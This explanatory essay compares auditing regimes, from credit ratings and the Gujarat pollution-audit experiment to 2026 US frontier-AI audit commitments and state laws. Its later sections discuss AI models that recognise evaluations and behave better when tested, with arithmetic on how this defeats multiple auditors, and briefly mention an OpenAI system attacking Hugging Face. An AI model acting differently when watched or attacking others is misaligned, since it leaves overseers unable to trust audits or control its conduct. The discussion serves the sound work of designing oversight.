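Two agencies with separate owners can still produce ratings that aren't independent, because both may rely on the issuer's description of the loans and on the same history of house prices. In October 2008, S&P's president told a US House committee that the historical data and assumptions behind its ratings had greatly underestimated what happened, as Bolton and colleagues recount. A second agency using similar data and assumptions would probably have made a similar mistake, even if both had analysed every loan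 honestly.

The European rule could protect investors better if a neutral party chose one of the two agencies, or if issuers had to disclose every preliminary rating they received. Either change would limit ratings shopping but would not reduce errors that both agencies make.

### Private ratings for American insurers

Insurers in the United States must hold capital against investment losses, and the amount depends partly on the investments' credit ratings. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards, accepts ratings from several agencies. An insurer that buys a high-yielding investment with a good rating earns more interest while holding less capital. It may therefore prefer a generous rating, even though it bears part of the loss if the borrower defaults.

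Egan-Jones is one of the agencies the NAIC recognises. Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) reports that Egan-Jones gave more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields, and the pattern was stronger among bonds that insurers typically buy. Higher yields usually signal higher risk, so a cautious investor would want to pay for the opposite pattern.

The same incentive applies to private credit, which is loans that investment firms arrange directly with companies. Insurers have bought a lot of it, often with a private rating that only the borrower and the investors can see. Outsiders can't compare such a rating with a competitor's, so the agency doesn't face the kind of pressure that Egan-Jones put on S&P. They also can't easily check later how well the agency's private ratings predicted defaults.

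In a comparison by the NAIC's analysts, private ratings averaged nearly three notches higher than the analysts' own assessments of the same investments. The analysts might have been too strict, so this doesn't prove that the agencies were wrong. But a gap of that size can greatly reduce the capital an insurer needs. Since January 2026, the NAIC has had a procedure for challenging ratings that differ from its analysts' view by three notches or more. A regulator's second opinion has an advantage over a second rating chosen by the insurer, because the regulator doesn't compete for the insurer's business.

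The policyholders have the greatest need for accurate ratings, but they neither choose the agency nor see its report. Something similar could happen with AI agents if a manufacturer needed a certificate only to satisfy its insurer or customers. The manufacturer would then have the same reason as the supplier to look for a lenient certifier, so it would not help if the manufacturer paid for the certificate instead of the supplier.

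### Random assignment and re-checks in Gujarat

The strongest evidence for a remedy comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and wastewater. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

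The old system already had formal safeguards. Auditors needed certification, could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates if they filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when an honest one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Licensing, which some now propose for AI auditors, had not been enough to ensure honest audits.

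The sample contained all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them, 233, to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of an honest audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
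- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The researchers also repeated some readings at factories under the old system and found that the audits there were unreliable. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit, but 59% of the repeated readings were above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeated ones. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

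The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued, however. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeated readings.

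Factories then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for extreme violations. The share of pollution readings within the legal limits barely changed.

The experiment introduced all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment removed the reward for leniency, the higher fee made proper measurements affordable, and the re-checks made lying riskier. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. A well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if no one checked the work, and a randomly assigned auditor could still skip the measurements if the fee were too small.

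The accuracy bonus may have had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at the factories in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, after falling during the previous year. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same moment, so another change at that time could have contributed.

The regulator adopted random assignment and re-checks in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study. A regulator can impose such a system because a factory that refuses an audit risks closure. For AI agents, some other body would need enough influence to impose it, such as a large marketplace for agents or a group of manufacturers that jointly refused certificates from certifiers the suppliers had chosen. The group could collect a fixed fee from every supplier, assign certifiers at random and pay a separate examiner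 to repeat one test in five. A certifier that invented results for ten agents would have about an 11% chance of escaping every re-check (0.8¹⁰).

Repeating a test exposes invented results more easily than it exposes a weak test. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same methods, so they could not have discovered a dangerous chemical that the rules left out. If an AI agent leaks data only in a situation that the standard test omits, an honest examiner who repeats the test will pass the agent again. The examiner should therefore repeat some tests exactly, to check that the certifier ran them, and use new tests on other agents to look for faults that the certifier's tests can't reveal.

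## Auditors for frontier AI companies in 2026

Six leading American AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Each will hire its own, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there. The audit results will matter to people who rely on certificates for individual agents. Many suppliers build their agents on models from the same few companies, so a fault in one model can appear in every agent built on it, and certifiers that examine the agents one at a time may all miss it.

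### One auditor for each company

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, and so does an independent external "auditor or evaluator". An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

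Officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. At that meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

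An auditor may therefore start work a month before standards are in place for the controls it will examine. If it helps to write those standards, it will later assess its own work. The auditor's job is also unclear. The White House's December statement describes auditors who "monitor model safety", whereas under the accord they assess a company's controls. An auditor could truthfully report that every control runs as designed even if the model has a dangerous tendency that none of them would detect.

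The accord requires only one external auditor per company. Even if six companies hired six different firms, each model would get only one outside opinion. If several hired the same firm, a mistake in its methods could affect all of them. The accord does not set up a licensing body. When a company's internal team disagrees with its external auditor, both report to a committee of the company's own board. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

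Audit firms also object, although they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, complains in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An auditor writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) wants rules that protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Such rules would help established firms keep out cheaper rivals, but the risk of undercutting is plausible, since garages in New York lost customers whose cars they had failed.

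### What the states require

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, followed transparency laws in California and New York that did not require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's audit rules. From January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety,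 but doesn't need a licence.

The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which mostly means publishing a safety framework and following it. An honest auditor could therefore approve a company that followed a weak framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency agency. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

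California has taken a different approach with two laws. One creates a state registry and bars unregistered firms from offering or conducting AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these measures. The other law (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set up a process by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending these organizations. The law doesn't require anyone to hire them.

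| | Who chooses the auditor | How many | Who approves auditors | If two auditors disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | One | Nobody | The company's board committee hears both its internal and external auditors |
| Illinois | The company | One a year | Nobody, but the law sets conditions | The law requires only one auditor |
| California | Left open; the audited company may pay | None required | State agency | No procedure |

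California's law might make it easier to find out whether auditors share a weakness. Applicants must tell the agency which benchmarks, technologies and methods they intend to use, and designated organisations must report on their methods every year. The agency could therefore notice if five of them relied on the same test set. But the law also requires the agency to promote consistency between audits and, where practicable, to let one report satisfy several similar requirements. These measures save money, but they could also reduce the number of separate examinations a model gets.

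Other states may go further. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors. A Massachusetts bill, still under negotiation in November, would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. Irwin (2026) writes in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that the organisations doing this work would see models before release. If a different organisation carried out each evaluation, a model could get three outside opinions a year, although it might change between them.

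The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough, not only whether the developers follow them. Irwin thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

### One standards body, or tests by rivals

In mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a single industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that the talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees stockbrokers in the United States.

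FINRA assigns its own examiners, and brokers can't switch to a more lenient rival. An AI body that worked the same way would end certifier shopping. It would also issue a single verdict, so outsiders wouldn't need to settle disagreements between auditors. But the body would depend on the companies it tested for technical help and probably for money, and if it missed a fault, there would be no second examiner to catch it.

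Elon Musk suggested nearly the opposite, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies test one another's models. A rival has the expertise and a motive to find faults, much as Egan-Jones had little reason to flatter the companies that S&P rated. But each company's rivals would test it in return, so the companies could learn to go easy on one another without any agreement. They would also have to give competitors access to unreleased products. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people consider the idea unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

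Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Bogen wants measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find.

### The case for competing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark argue for a third arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve, then license several private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Every company would have to hire one of these regulators. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences if they failed to meet its targets. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the system would regulate.

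Proponents of private regulators argue that legislators and civil servants lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation doesn't make companies answer to the public. Private regulators could hire specialists and would profit from inventing better and cheaper ways to test models. If one regulator's methods became outdated or needlessly expensive, companies could move to another.

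California nearly adopted a system with several certifiers. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models for renewable three-year terms. In a lawsuit over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it.

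The dropped version would have given companies a strong reason to get certified and to find a lenient certifier, because an undeserved certificate would have offered the same legal protection as a deserved one. The final law weakens both incentives.

One argument for a single strong body is that competition often, though not always, made certifiers more lenient in the earlier evidence on ratings and inspections. In Strausz's model, a certifier that serves the whole market can also stay honest at a lower fee than several that share it. A single body could bring scarce specialists together and compare faults across all the companies. But its blind spots would apply to every model, and a company or government that gained influence over it would face no other examiner.

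American accounting has a mixed system. Private firms audit companies that sell securities to the public, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit, oversees the auditors. A similar board for AI could assign auditors and repeat some of their tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat, while letting the auditors develop different methods.

### Paying regulators to stay alert

Whether a regulatory market works depends heavily on how the government rewards the regulators. Bova, Di Stefano and Han examine this in *Both eyes open* (2023), using evolutionary game theory. In such models, participants try different strategies instead of calculating the best one in advance, and successful strategies spread as others copy them.

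The players are AI companies and private regulators. A company can develop AI safely or cut corners to get ahead of its competitors, and it can learn to adapt to how hard its regulator looks. A regulator can invest in good methods for detecting unsafe behaviour or save the money. The government chooses between two ways of rewarding regulators:

- A bounty incentive pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour.
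- A vigilant incentive always pays the regulator, unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

Bova and colleagues warn that bounties can easily defeat their own purpose. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a thorough regulator spends $3 million more per company than a cheap one and catches all unsafe behaviour, while the cheap one catches none. The reward is $8 million under either scheme, and the government discovers half of the cases that a cheap regulator misses. A regulator's average profit per company, leaving out its ordinary fees, is then:

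| What companies do | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, cheap | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cut corners | $5m | $0 | $5m | $4m |
| Cut corners only under a cheap regulator | −$3m | $0 | $5m | $4m |
| Always act safely | −$3m | $0 | $5m | $8m |

At first, companies cut corners everywhere, so bounties make thorough regulation profitable and more regulators adopt it. Companies then learn to behave well whenever their regulator is thorough. Thorough regulators no longer catch anyone, so they lose $3 million per company. Cheap regulators replace them, and companies cut corners again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a regulator that deters every violation never collects it.

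The vigilant incentive pays regulators for deterrence. A cheap regulator risks losing its reward whenever companies take advantage of it, so being thorough pays better as long as the reward multiplied by the chance that the government discovers a miss exceeds the extra cost of thorough work. If that extra cost were $3 million and the government discovered only 30% of misses, the reward would have to be more than $10 million.

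If companies always acted safely, cheap regulators would earn more than thorough ones, and they could spread until some company noticed and took advantage. The calculation leaves out certifier shopping. At a discovery rate of 50%, the thorough regulator is only $1 million better off per company, so leniency would be more profitable if it brought in more than that in extra fees.

Neither the accord nor the Illinois law includes a vigilant incentive. The law prevents a developer from paying more for a favourable report, but an auditor that misses a serious fault still keeps its fee. California's power to suspend auditors comes closer, since the agency must consider conduct that casts doubt on their competence, but the agency can act on a missed fault only after someone discovers it.

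### How separate the auditors would be

If a government did require several auditors, it might have trouble finding enough people to staff them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related questions about how companies govern themselves. Latham & Watkins expects the same problem in Illinois. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI researchers may lack auditing experience or be too close to the companies.

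Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. He tells Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a team can't audit a role it lacks. Providing two complete teams for each of six companies would take a great many specialists. Audit firms that can't hire enough of them may share consultants or recruit from the same few laboratories, and the recruits will bring similar ideas about what to test. Illinois requires each audit report to list the people involved, which could reveal some of this overlap if companies don't redact the names.

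Close personal ties between evaluators and AI companies are already causing disputes. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated an incident this year in which an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended, and says it takes no money from frontier companies. This doesn't show that the investigation was biased, but some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. New firms without such ties may also lack the expertise.

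Auditors could also end up using the same tests. Eric Syphard of Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients, told Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and leave out, for example, how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary. If several auditors bought the same test set with these gaps, they would all miss the same faults.

Auditors with different staff and tests may still get their evidence from the same source, the company they are auditing. Illinois gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read documents on its premises. If the company leaves out an important record, a second auditor who reads the same files will miss it too. Bybit's three signers had a similar problem when they all relied on one falsified website.

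Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary details, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Chiodo considers the redaction clause fatal to safety. He also argues that auditors need to talk to staff, because even a million documents can be useless to them. But he worries that evaluators who work in the company's office and socialise with its staff will become reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who directs a consultancy, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Two auditors embedded in the same company could both be captured this way, so a second auditor might be more useful if it works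 from outside.

### Models that behave differently when tested

An AI model can itself lead several auditors to make the same mistake. If it detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, every auditor who judges it by its behaviour may pass it, even if they work independently and use different tests.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Today's models are considerably more capable. However, recognising a test when asked doesn't show that a model would notice one unprompted or change its behaviour.

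In a study from August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning, when the person seemed to work for an AI company. An auditor who sounds like an AI company employee might see a more careful model than the public does.

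Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this no longer shows in newer models. An auditor who searches a model's reasoning for signs of recognition may therefore find nothing even if the model has recognised the test.

Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of recognising every relevant test and behaving well throughout, whoever runs the tests. If it doesn't, each auditor has an independent 10% chance of missing the fault. One auditor then passes the model 37% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), and requiring more auditors to approve can't bring this below 30%. Pairing one auditor with an examiner who studies records of the model's real use lowers the rate to 18.5% (0.37 × 0.5), even if the examiner misses half of all faults, provided their errors are independent.

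To hide bad behaviour from auditors, the model would have to recognise every test. If it had a 90% chance of recognising each one independently, it would have only a 0.5% chance of recognising all fifty (0.9⁵⁰). But tests in one collection often resemble one another, so a single clue, such as an implausible company name or an unusually tidy set of files, might reveal them all. Auditors who write their own scenarios would be less likely to repeat each other's clues. It would also help if the model behaved well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested, since it would then behave better in real use too.

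Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt doubts that random samples of real conversations are enough, because they don't let people anticipate new problems. Random sampling would be very unlikely to find a disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations, whereas a test can deliberately create the conditions for it. An audit probably needs both kinds of evidence, and the accord doesn't specify either.

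### Two examinations of the same model

Researchers could measure how independent auditors are by having two examine the same model separately and comparing the faults they find. Few evaluations have come close to this. In December 2024, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1, but they had worked on it together. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning models to be at least as well aligned as its own, so a rival's report need not be hostile. But each company ran its own set of tests, so readers can't tell from the two reports how often both would miss the same fault.

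With a suitable comparison of the two auditors' findings, an investigator could also estimate how many faults both had missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and seeing how many turn up in the next. Suppose Alpha finds 20 faults in a model, Beta finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. Beta has found 12 of Alpha's 20, or 60%. If the auditors are independent and all faults are equally easy to find, Beta's 15 should also be about 60% of the total, so the model has about 25 faults. The auditors have found 23 between them, which leaves about two that both missed.

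The estimate is too low if the auditors share a blind spot. Suppose the model has another ten faults that appear only when it detects no signs of testing. Neither auditor finds them, so the estimate is still 25, although the true number is 35. Auditors who think alike will also find many of the same faults, which lowers the estimate and makes the model look safer. If Alpha had also found all 15 of Beta's faults, the method would estimate that none remained.

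As with the planted bad agents described earlier, a developer could check for such a blind spot by training faults into a copy of the model, including a few that appear only outside tests, and seeing which ones each auditor finds. But the developer shouldn't be the only one to choose the faults, since it could choose ones that its auditor was sure to catch.
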